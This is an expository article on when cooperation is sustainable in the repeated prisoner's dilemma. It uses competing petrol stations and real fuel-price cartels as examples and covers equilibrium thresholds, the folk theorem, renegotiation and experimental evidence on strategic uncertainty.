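# When cooperation holds and when it breaks down in repeated interaction

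## The prisoner's dilemma, repetition and what a model can show

A repeated game is a mathematical model in which the same parties face the same choice again and again and can respond to what the others did before. Economists, political scientists and biologists use repeated games to study how people, firms or states pursuing their own ends may come to cooperate when nobody can force them to. Much of that work starts from a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma.

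Two filling stations stand on opposite sides of a road. They buy petrol at the same wholesale price, and drivers can see both price boards. Each Monday, each owner sets a high or low price for the week without knowing what the other will choose. If both go high, each earns 3 (in thousands of dollars). If both go low, each earns 1. If only one goes low, it attracts nearly all the drivers and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. To *cooperate* is to benefit the other at some loss to oneself, which here means keeping the price high, although drivers then pay more. To *defect* is to withhold that benefit for private gain, which here means undercutting.

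These profits are invented, but real firms also have an incentive to undercut each other. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019), a study of petrol prices in Perth, Australia, cites an estimate of about 20 for the price elasticity of a station's daily sales. This means that a 1 percent price cut increases a station's daily sales by roughly 20 percent.

### A single round

Game theorists give the four payoffs standard names: the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Most authors add the condition 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The filling stations' payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, meet both conditions.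 Taking turns would bring each owner an average of 2.5 a week, compared with 3 if both kept their prices high.

In a single week considered alone, if the neighbour goes high, undercutting earns 5 and holding the price earns 3. If the neighbour goes low, undercutting earns 1 and holding the price earns 0. Defection is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same is true for the neighbour, so both go low and earn 1 each when they could have had 3. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs, not whether the other is rational.

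In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story that gave the game its name, in which two prisoners can each confess or stay silent.

Four payoffs are more than the analysis needs. Subtract P from each of them and divide by R − P, and mutual defection becomes 0, mutual cooperation becomes 1, and two numbers remain:

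- the temptation, g = (T − R) / (R − P) = (5 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 1
- the sucker's loss, ℓ = (P − S) / (R − P) = (1 − 0) / (3 − 1) = 0.5

| One owner's payoff | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3, normalised 1 | S = 0, normalised −ℓ = −0.5 |
| Defect | T = 5, normalised 1 + g = 2 | P = 1, normalised 0 |

When g = 1, the extra payoff from undercutting a cooperative neighbour for one week equals the difference between a week of mutual cooperation and a week of mutual defection. In theory, the rescaling doesn't change how anyone should play. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 experimental papers and found no significant effect of the original payoff scale on cooperation.

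### The same game, over and over

In the repeated version, the single interaction is called the *stage game* and each play of it is a *round*. A *strategy* is now a plan that gives a move for every possible history, including histories the plan would never lead to. Two examples are "always defect" and *grim trigger*, which cooperates until anyone defects and then defects for ever.

Comparing strategies requires adding up payoffs over time, with later payoffs weighted by the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away counts δ² times as much, and so on. A steady payoff of x per round is then worth x / (1 − δ) in total. With δ = 0.9, mutual cooperation at the filling stations is worth 30 and mutual defection 10.

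δ can represent patience, since most people prefer money now to money later, or the probability of another round, since a station may close or change hands. John Nash noticed that the two are mathematically equivalent, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. When both apply, δ is the product of the discount factor for patience and the probability of another round. If interest is 5 percent a year and there is a 2 percent chance each week that one of the stations shuts, δ is about 0.999 × 0.98, or 0.98, because interest hardly matters over a week. If the owners could change prices only once a year, δ would be about 0.33, mostly because the stations would probably not both survive until the next round. A low δ may therefore reflect long rounds or a fragile relationship rather than an impatient owner.

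A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by deviating. Mutual defection is the only one in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but the repeated game has others. For example, both owners playing grim trigger is an equilibrium when δ is 0.9. Keeping the high price is then worth 30 to each owner, while undercutting brings 5 this week and 1 each week after that, for a discounted total of 14.

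A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that would not be worth carrying out, as long as nobody has to carry it out. For example, an owner may keep the price up for fear of a response that the neighbour would have no reason to make. Reinhard Selten's concept of *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which he first proposed in 1965, rules this out by requiring the strategies to be best replies to each other after every possible history, so that every threat would be worth carrying out.

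The one-shot deviation principle makes it manageable to check that no player ever gains by deviating, even though there are infinitely many histories and ways to deviate. It is enough to check that no player gains, after any history, by departing from the strategy in one round and then going back to it. Roughly, this works because discounting makes very distant rounds count for almost nothing, so if a player gains from an endless deviation, they also gain from a long but finite part of it. Either the last departure in that part is a gain by itself, or the player can drop it without loss and check the one before. Since the finite deviation is a gain overall, this process must reach a single departure that is a gain by itself.

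Grim trigger requires checking only two kinds of history. If nobody has undercut yet, a single deviation lowers an owner's payoff from 30 to 14, as above. Once somebody has undercut, the strategy has both owners stay low, which is worth 10 to each, while going high for one week earns 0 now and 9 afterwards. Neither deviation is profitable, so the pair of grim triggers is subgame-perfect at δ = 0.9.

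*Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, fails the same check. Suppose both owners play it and one undercut the other last week by mistake. Her neighbour is now supposed to retaliate. If he does, they take turns undercutting each other, and he earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 26.3. If he lets it pass just once, both return to the high price, which is worth 30. He would do better not to retaliate, so the strategy relies on a threat that neither owner would want to carry out. Two players of tit-for-tat are still in Nash equilibrium here, because undercutting first loses more than it gains.

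### Stable for selfish reasons

Cooperation is *instrumentally stable* when each party's own goals give it reason to keep cooperating, given how the others would respond if it stopped. The formal counterpart is subgame-perfect equilibrium. Instrumental stability is easy to confuse with altruism, contract or moral approval.

Altruism changes the payoffs. Suppose each owner valued every dollar of the neighbour's profit at 70 cents. If the neighbour held the price, holding it too would be worth 3 + 2.1 = 5.1, and undercutting would be worth 5. If the neighbour undercut, holding the price would be worth 3.5 and undercutting 1.7. These owners would cooperate even in a single round, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

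A binding contract also changes the payoffs, because a court can enforce it. A fine of more than 2 for undercutting would remove the incentive to undercut within a single week. Game theorists call games without binding agreements *non-cooperative*, which is unfortunate because the players may well still cooperate. They do so only because of what they can expect from each other.

Calling the filling stations cooperative does not imply moral approval, since they are a price cartel and their customers pay more because it is stable. Canada's Competition Bureau investigated real stations in four cities in Québec, where it believed petrol retailers were fixing prices by telephone. Clark and Houde (2014), in *The Effect of Explicit Communication on Pricing*, found that retail margins there had stayed about 20 percent above those in the rest of the province for more than two years before the investigation.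 When the Bureau made its investigation public with search warrants in May 2006, margins fell by about 2.25 cents a litre (30 percent), or a little over a dollar on a 50-litre tank. The exact figure deserves some caution because most of the analysis relies on only six stations in the four cities, and one of the two economists had been an expert in a class action against the retailers. By September 2012 seven companies and 27 individuals had pleaded guilty, though other cases were still open. Under the law at the time, prosecutors had to prove that the cartel had harmed competition, so an unsuccessful cartel was not a crime, as *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec* explains.

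### What an equilibrium does and does not establish

A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium shows that nobody gains by defecting under particular payoffs, δ and strategies. Other equilibria can exist under the same conditions. "Always defect" on both sides passes the single-deviation check at every δ, because an owner who goes high while the neighbour stays low loses 1 and gains nothing later. For patient players, the folk theorem adds equilibria at nearly every level of cooperation between none and full.

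This is why the Québec retailers needed to phone each other. In one of the four cities, with 25 stations, a typical price increase took 65 calls. Talk does not change which outcomes are equilibria, because it changes neither the payoffs nor δ. Clark and Houde therefore think it serves mainly for selection, which means getting everyone onto the same equilibrium at the same time.

Petrol retailers in Perth moved from one pricing pattern to another between April 2009 and August 2012, with no recorded talk between them. Since 2001 a state programme has required every petrol station there to submit its next day's price by 2 pm and hold it for 24 hours, and anyone can see the prices online. Few real markets come this close to the textbook model. According to Byrne and de Roos, the market's structure, demand and regulation changed little between 2009 and 2015. BP, the largest retailer with about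 22 percent of stations, tried out price changes, waited to see who followed and fought a short price war with Caltex. By the end, the big chains were raising prices every Thursday and then cutting them by 2 cents a day until the next. Average margins rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after it. Part of that rise was a national trend. Compared with other Australian cities, margins in Perth rose by an extra 1 to 3.5 cents, depending on the years compared.

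The more profitable pattern had presumably been available all along, but the retailers lacked a shared understanding of it. An observer in 2008 could not have predicted from g, ℓ and δ that they were about to acquire one. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the retailers communicated directly. Similarly, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from laboratory experiments that most people will not necessarily cooperate just because cooperation can be an equilibrium.

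Some philosophers think that even this concedes too much to the model. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, argue that the game has rarely explained any real event. One of their examples is a price war between two filling stations. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma in some respects and differs in others, and anyone who uses the game to explain it has to show why the differences do not matter. Real owners, for instance, choose among dozens of prices and usually have more than one competitor nearby. This is a good objection to assuming that the game explains a price war without checking further. It does not affect the conditional statement, which is mathematical, but it does mean that connecting that statement to a real price war takes evidence from outside the model, such as the 15 years of daily prices used in Perth.

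Nor does an equilibrium show that cooperating is the best policy for every agent. Each strategy in it is a best reply to the other strategies in it, and against a different opponent it may do badly. With δ = 0.9 the totals for one owner are:

| Owner's strategy | Neighbour always cooperates | Neighbour plays grim trigger | Neighbour always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
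| Grim trigger | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

No row is highest in every column, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same is true of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in general. An owner who plays grim trigger gives up 20 if the neighbour would have cooperated no matter what, and loses 1 if the neighbour would never have cooperated.

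## How the prospect of retaliation makes cooperation pay

At δ = 0.9, an owner who undercuts a neighbour playing grim trigger earns a total of 14 instead of 30. With a lower δ, later weeks count for less, and if δ is low enough, the extra profit this week outweighs the later losses.

### The threshold for grim trigger

In normalised payoffs, an owner who keeps cooperating earns 1 in every round, which is worth 1 / (1 − δ). An owner who undercuts earns 1 + g now and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

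1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 1 ≥ 1 + g − δ(1 + g), which rearranges to

δ ≥ g / (1 + g)

An owner who waits a few weeks before undercutting faces the same comparison then. For the filling stations g is 1, so the threshold for δ is 0.5. With g = 2 it would be 0.67, and with g = 9 it would be 0.9. Owners who set prices weekly have a δ of about 0.98, well above 0.5. If they could set prices only once a year, δ would be about 0.33, too low for them to keep both prices high.

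A different punishment would not help them, because grim trigger already holds a defector to 0 for ever, and an owner can guarantee at least 0 in every round by always going low. They could still take turns, with one going high while the other undercuts, and both go low for ever if either breaks the pattern. The owner whose turn it is to go high loses ℓ this year and makes 1 + g next year, so keeping to the pattern is worthwhile when δ(1 + g) ≥ ℓ, which here means δ ≥ 0.25. This works because ℓ is small. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which the only equilibrium below δ = 0.5 is for both players to defect in every round.

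The sucker's loss does not appear in the grim-trigger condition because two players who both follow the strategy never suffer it. But real people pay attention to it because they cannot be sure the other player will cooperate.

Experimenters can set δ by ending the game with a fixed probability after each round. When Roth and Murnighan first did this in 1978, 19 percent of first moves were cooperative at δ = 0.105, 30 percent at 0.5 and 36 percent at 0.895. The effect was modest, but their subjects played only one repeated game at each δ, against a programmed opponent, and only the best player won a prize. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their pooled data to estimate that, with the same payoffs, these rates would be 20, 50 and 81 percent by a player's fifteenth repeated game. For those payoffs, cooperation cannot be an equilibrium when δ is below the grim-trigger threshold of one third. The predicted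 rate is low below that threshold and high far above it, but at δ = 0.5 about half the players would still defect, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium.

### Shorter punishments

Grim trigger is harsher than it needs to be when δ is well above the threshold. Suppose that after a defection both owners go low for k rounds and then return to the high price. The defector gains g once and loses 1 in each of the next k rounds, so the punishment deters when

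g ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^k

At δ = 0.75 and g = 1, one round of punishment reduces the defector's payoff by 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1 from defecting. Two rounds reduce it by 0.75 + 0.5625 = 1.3125, which is more than the gain. The threat is also credible, because an owner who goes high alone during these rounds loses ℓ without shortening the punishment.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest δ that deters when g = 1 |
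|---|---|
| 1 | No δ below 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.52 |
| For ever | 0.50 |

Most of the deterrence comes from the first few rounds of punishment. If no owner ever cuts the price, the length of the punishment doesn't affect what the owners earn, because they never carry it out. But after one accidental price cut at δ = 0.9, grim trigger leaves each owner with a total of 10, while two weeks of low prices followed by a return to high ones leave each with 26.2. The length of the punishment therefore matters a great deal when players can misread each other's moves.

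### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat also retaliates for only one round, but a defector can end the retaliation only by cooperating while the other player defects. To find when two players will stick to tit-for-tat, we can consider an owner whose neighbour plays it. The neighbour's next move depends only on the owner's last one, so the owner's best move depends only on whether the neighbour is about to cooperate or defect. That leaves three plans to compare: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating.

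Always defecting brings 1 + g once and 0 afterwards, just as it does against grim trigger, so cooperating is at least as good when δ ≥ g / (1 + g). Alternating brings 1 + g, then −ℓ, then 1 + g again, and so on. Over each pair of rounds, cooperating is at least as good when 1 + δ ≥ 1 + g − δℓ, which gives

δ ≥ g / (1 + ℓ)

Both conditions have to hold. The thresholds for the filling stations are 0.5 and 2/3, so tit-for-tat requires a δ of at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger would keep prices high, but an owner facing tit-for-tat would earn about 7.8 in total by alternating and only 7.5 by cooperating.

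When both conditions hold, neither owner gains by departing from tit-for-tat while the other plays it, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is generally not subgame-perfect, as the earlier example of a mistaken price cut showed at δ = 0.9. An owner whose neighbour has just undercut her chooses between the same two streams of payoffs, alternation if she retaliates and mutual cooperation if she doesn't, so she wants to retaliate only if δ is no higher than g / (1 + ℓ). Below that value, either owner would also gain by starting the alternation unprovoked. Owners are therefore willing both to retaliate when provoked and to cooperate otherwise only when δ is exactly g / (1 + ℓ), and histories in which both have just defected then require g = ℓ as well. No δ makes tit-for-tat subgame-perfect for the filling stations, though the strategy has done well in tournaments against other strategies.

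### The folk theorem

Patient owners can sustain other outcomes besides high prices every week. Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repetition allows a huge range of outcomes, and they called this result the folk theorem because nobody had published it. The theorem relies on two ideas and assumes that everyone sees what everyone else has done.

Average payoffs per round are *feasible* if some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces them. The owners can average 3 each by always going high, or 2.5 each by taking turns, but they cannot average 4 each. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. For a filling station this is 1, since an owner who goes low earns at least that much. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff on average, because the player could do better by maximizing his or her own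 profit in every round.

In Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971), players threaten to return forever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game if anyone deviates. If they are patient enough, this threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than that equilibrium does. Grim trigger is an example. The threat is credible because no player gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin point out, however, that Friedman claimed only that the strategies were a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

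Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, with two players, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce any feasible payoffs above the minimax, again if the players are patient enough. This adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection already gives each player the minimax payoff, but it adds a lot in a market that Farrell and Maskin (1989) use as an example in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two firms choose how much to sell, production costs nothing, and the price is 2 minus the total quantity. In a single round each firm sells 2/3 and earns 4/9, while a monopolist would sell 1 and earn 1. With Friedman's threat, the firms can share the monopoly profit in any way that gives each more than 4/9. But either firm can also hold the other's profit down to 0 by selling 2, which drives the price to zero. With threats like that, they can sustain any split that gives both a positive profit.

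Flooding the market also wipes out the profits of the firm that does it, so that firm needs a reason to carry out the punishment. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had solved this problem for players who do not discount the future. In their solution, the others punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that player, and so on. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the victim, each punishment has to last longer than the one before. This does not work when players discount the future, because very distant rounds count for almost nothing, so extending a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to its severity.

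Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is simpler. After any deviation, each player limits the other's payoff as much as possible for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again. It has to last long enough to cancel the gain from defecting, but not so long that a player would rather give up on returning to cooperation.

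Two players can punish each other by holding each other's payoffs down at the same time, but three or more may be unable to do this all at once. Punishment can also be limited when players' payoffs always move together. Suppose three people each pick one of two options, and all receive 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third down to 0 by picking different options. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives the group an average below 1/4, because someone can always secure at least that much right away. Since all three always receive the same payoff, the group cannot punish one member without punishing everyone, and it cannot reward anyone for punishing without also rewarding the person punished.

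Where payoffs can move independently of each other, *player-specific punishments* get round this:

1. Everyone follows the agreed plan until one player deviates.
2. The others hold that player down to the minimax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain.
3. Everyone then moves to a permanent new arrangement. It is worse for the defector than the original plan, and it gives each of the others slightly more than they would get if they had been the defector.

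Anyone who fails to punish in step 2 becomes the next target and forfeits the bonus in step 3. For a patient player, a small bonus that lasts forever outweighs the temporary loss from punishing.

### Lopsided bargains

The folk theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will happen. Low prices for ever remain an equilibrium at every δ, and many of the cooperative equilibria give the players very unequal payoffs. Suppose one owner alternates between undercutting and pricing high, while his neighbour prices high every week. He earns 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on, and she earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on. If either breaks the pattern, both price low for ever.

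At δ = 0.9 this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At the start of a week in which she is due to earn nothing, going along is worth 14.2 to her and refusing is worth 10. When both are due to charge the high price, going along is worth 15.8 and undercutting is worth 14. She averages about 1.5 a week and he about 4, but accepting this is in her interest as long as she expects the alternative to be a permanent price war. Cooperation that self-interest keeps stable can therefore be quite exploitative.

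Economists have complained about this abundance. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Jean Tirole, who called it "an embarrassment of riches". They also quote a later paper in which Fudenberg and Maskin themselves admit that the theory makes no sharp predictions. The folk theorem is still useful for ruling out explanations. If an owner averages less than 1 a week, for instance, self-interest and a correct reading of the neighbour's strategy cannot together explain why she stays in the arrangement.

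### Renegotiation

The threat of grim trigger deters undercutting only if the owners will not later agree to drop the punishment. Suppose one owner undercuts, then phones her neighbour the following Monday to suggest that they forget about it. At δ = 0.9, each would earn a total of 10 from then on under grim trigger and 30 if they returned to the high price, so he has every reason to agree. But if she knew in advance that he would, she could earn 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32 by undercutting, more than the 30 from holding the price.

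Subgame perfection does not rule this out, because it requires only that no player would gain by abandoning the punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin argue that requiring only this is inconsistent with economists' usual assumption that players will settle on one of the better equilibria, presumably by talking it over at the start. If players can do that, they can also talk after somebody has cheated.

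Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads the players into a situation where both would be better off switching to another part of the same plan. Grim trigger fails this test because, once the punishment starts, both players would rather go back to cooperating. The solution is a punishment that benefits the victim, who then has no reason to call it off. After undercutting, the cheat has to keep her price high for a week while her neighbour undercuts her, and then both return to the high price.

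With δ = 0.9, undercutting now brings her 5 in the first week, 0 in the second and 3 a week after that. The discounted total is 29.3, less than the 30 she would get by continuing to cooperate. Once she has cheated, accepting the punishment is worth 27 to her. If she refuses it for a week, it starts again, and her total is only 25.3. Her neighbour can expect 32 from punishing her and 30 from letting her off, so he gains nothing by forgiving her.

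A one-week punishment of this kind requires a δ of at least 2/3, and a two-week punishment requires at least about 0.58. Farrell and Maskin note that, in general, requiring renegotiation-proofness does not raise the δ needed for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Other games are more restrictive. When two firms compete by choosing quantities, a firm that already takes nearly all the monopoly profit cannot punish its rival without giving up some of its own profit. For patient firms to split the full monopoly profit, each firm's share must exceed the threshold in the table.

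| Punishments allowed | Each firm's share must exceed |
|---|---|
| Return for ever to the single-round equilibrium (Friedman) | 44% |
| Any credible punishment (Fudenberg and Maskin) | 0% |
| Weakly renegotiation-proof (Farrell and Maskin) | 11% |
| Renegotiation-proof and never wasteful, so that total profit stays at its maximum even during punishments | 25% |

If the firms choose prices and customers all go to the cheaper one, the limit is tighter still. A firm being punished can undercut its rival by a cent and take the whole market, so the rival can profit from punishing only if it sets its price at random, so that the other firm can't predict it. Even then, each firm must get almost a third of the monopoly profit. Real filling stations choose among many prices and are probably closer to this case than to the prisoner's dilemma, so the reassuring result for two prices may not apply to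 them.

Weak renegotiation-proofness also admits some equilibria that it arguably should not. Two owners who always go low pass the test because their plan contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a *strongly* renegotiation-proof equilibrium as a weakly renegotiation-proof one that never leaves both players worse off than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient players, this rules out permanent defection and every other outcome that both could improve on. The lopsided bargain survives because nothing can make her better off without making him worse off. But some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including the market with price-setting firms when δ is close to 1.

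Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the weak condition independently and strengthened it in a way that always leaves at least one solution. By Farrell and Maskin's account, their version lets players resist a tempting alternative if that alternative is open to challenge. A set of equilibria passes if, whenever another set beats it, it can beat that set in return, either directly or through a chain of others. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this reasoning would always persuade the players, particularly when the alternative passes the same test. Oddly, in the prisoner's dilemma, only cyclic behaviour survives the test for some intermediate values of δ.

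Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, observes that the game ahead is the same after every history. If players could never treat a defection as a reason to behave differently, no threat would work and cooperation would be impossible. He therefore allows punishments that hurt both sides, as long as the players could not find another self-enforcing plan whose worst moments are better for both than the punishment. Two owners in a price war might accept it because any replacement agreement would need an equally unpleasant threat. As δ approaches 1, the loss of cooperation due to this requirement shrinks to zero.

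The disagreement is mostly about how binding an agreement remains once players renegotiate. De Marzo, whose 1988 work Farrell and Maskin also describe, lets any player insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then reach every outcome the folk theorem allows. *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* points out that in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, renegotiation-proofness counterintuitively implies that cooperation increases as contributing becomes more expensive.

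Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested how communication affects collusion in a laboratory game where cooperation could be an equilibrium if players understood that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped. A chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, although some theories predict that it should weaken those threats and make collusion harder. Perhaps people who can talk after a defection are more inclined to repair the agreement than to cheat in the hope of being forgiven. If so, renegotiation may be less of a danger to real cartels than it is to grim trigger in theory.

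## Doubt about what the other player will do

Grim trigger keeps prices high at δ = 0.9 if each owner knows that the other is playing it, but real owners cannot know this. The neighbour may have decided to charge the low price every week, and an owner who charges the high price against such a neighbour earns nothing in the first week. *Strategic uncertainty* is doubt about which strategy the other player is using, even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Because of it, two owners who would both prefer high prices may charge low ones only because each suspects that the other will.

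### Choosing between two strategies

To measure how much doubt cooperation can survive, economists usually reduce the endless list of possible strategies to two, grim trigger and always defect. With δ = 0.75, the discounted totals for one owner are:

| Owner's strategy | Neighbour plays grim trigger | Neighbour always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Grim trigger does better than always defecting by 4 if the neighbour also plays grim trigger, and worse by 1 if the neighbour always defects. The weekly choice of a price is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the choice between these two strategies is a *coordination game*, in which each player does best by matching the other. Both owners would rather match on grim trigger than on always defecting.

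In normalised payoffs, grim trigger is worth 1 / (1 − δ) against itself and −ℓ against a permanent defector. Always defecting is worth 1 + g against grim trigger and 0 against itself. For an owner who thinks the neighbour plays grim trigger with probability p, grim trigger is at least as good when

p / (1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g)

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's concept of *risk dominance* picks out the strategy that does better against someone who is equally likely to choose either one. Setting p to 1/2 and multiplying by 2 gives 1 / (1 − δ) − ℓ ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

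δ ≥ (g + ℓ) / (1 + g + ℓ)

This is the grim-trigger threshold with g + ℓ in place of g. It is 0.6 for the filling stations, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. If their sucker's loss were 8 instead of 0.5, the grim-trigger threshold would still be 0.5, but cooperation would be risk dominant only if δ were at least 0.9.

Few people will think the chances are exactly even, so it is more useful to solve the inequality for p:

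p ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ))

Dal Bó and Fréchette call the right-hand side *SizeBAD*, short for the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. An owner who thinks the chance of a cooperative neighbour is below this value does better to defect. When δ is below the grim-trigger threshold, no belief makes cooperation worthwhile, so they set SizeBAD to 1.

| δ | Gain from grim trigger if the neighbour plays it | Loss if the neighbour always defects | SizeBAD |
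|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1 | 0.06 |

The loss is the same in every row because an owner who plays grim trigger is exploited only once before also setting a low price. The gain rises with δ because cooperation can last longer. At δ = 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but an owner has reason to try it only if certain that the neighbour will cooperate. With weekly prices and a δ of 0.98, a 1 percent chance that the neighbour will cooperate is enough reason to try. Doubt is therefore a bigger obstacle when the relationship may well end soon or when a player loses a lot by cooperating first if the other doesn't cooperate.

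Considering only two strategies is a simplification. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat changes nothing, since the two earn the same totals against each other, against themselves and against a permanent defector. But some neighbours may be more forgiving. Against one who always cooperates, undercutting every week is worth 20 at δ = 0.75, while holding the price is worth only 12, so an owner who expects to meet such neighbours has more reason to defect than the formula implies. SizeBAD is best treated as a rough index of how fragile cooperation is, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts what people do.

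### Laboratory evidence

Most of the relevant experiments use the same random ending as Roth and Murnighan's. Two students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma through computers, knowing δ and seeing each other's moves, and earn money for their points. When the game ends, each student starts a new one with a new partner.

For *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) recruited 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, students played games of known length. No two students played each other more than once, and the pairing ensured that nobody's choices could affect how later partners treated them. From the fourth game on, students in the die-roll sessions cooperated 9 percent of the time when games lasted a single round,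 27 percent when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5, and 37 percent when it was 0.75.

He also compared two payoff tables. Both had T = 100 points and S = 10, but the first had R = 65 and P = 35, while the second had R = 75 and P = 45. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.54 for the first table and 0.45 for the second, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the second. Both students cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first table and 19 percent with the second. The theory correctly predicts a difference, but 19 percent is still low. Strategic uncertainty could explain this, since SizeBAD for the second table is about 0.88, meaning that a student needed to be almost 90 percent sure the partner would cooperate before cooperation was worth trying.

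Students in that experiment played at most ten repeated games under each set of rules. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave 266 New York University undergraduates much more practice. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with δ and the payoffs unchanged from game to game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 for everyone, while R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the student. The last two columns show how many students cooperated in the first round.

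| δ | R | SizeBAD | First repeated game | All repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

In their first repeated game, students responded only weakly to these differences. Across all the games, treatments with a lower SizeBAD had more cooperation, except for one pair. The amount by which δ exceeds the grim-trigger threshold predicts cooperation less well. It is 0.42 at δ = 0.5 and R = 48, and 0.35 at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, but students cooperated 39 percent of the time in the first case and 61 percent in the second.

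Cooperation was also risk dominant in that first case, but it still did not take hold. Cooperating was the better choice only if a student believed the chance of a cooperative partner was at least 38 percent. About 39 percent of partners did begin by cooperating, so students with accurate beliefs would have been close to indifferent, which may be why neither strategy prevailed.

In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette extend the comparison to 15 papers, with 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They sorted the combinations by whether cooperation could be an equilibrium and by whether it was risk dominant, and calculated how many subjects cooperated in the first round.

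| Repeated game | No cooperative equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium | Not risk dominant | Risk dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34.3% | 51.2% | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Seventh | 13.9% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 55.9% |
| Fifteenth | 16.7% | 53.1% | 20.3% | 63.1% |

With practice, people mostly learn to defect where cooperation is hopeless, but they learn much less reliably to cooperate where it could work. When cooperation could be an equilibrium but was not risk dominant, subjects cooperated about as rarely as they do in single-round games. Fewer than half of the subjects contributed to the figures for the fifteenth game, because some experiments stopped earlier. Papers that share at least one author with the survey supplied 73 percent of the subjects, though the survey reports that the main results hold in other people's data.

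Risk dominance leaves a lot of variation unexplained. The sucker's loss can matter a lot even where cooperation is risk dominant, as two treatments with δ = 0.875 show. When g and ℓ were both 1/3, 86 percent of subjects cooperated at the start of the seventh repeated game, compared with only about a third when g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5. SizeBAD is about 0.05 in the first treatment and 0.35 in the second. By the fifteenth game, an increase of 0.1 in SizeBAD was associated with a drop of about 11 percentage points in cooperation among treatments where cooperation was risk dominant. SizeBAD had no clear effect in treatments where it was not.

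These results are good evidence that strategic uncertainty matters, but weaker evidence for this particular formula. A rival index, the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, also predicts cooperation well. In the treatments experimenters have chosen so far, the two indices are so closely correlated (−0.92 in the seventh game) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which is better.

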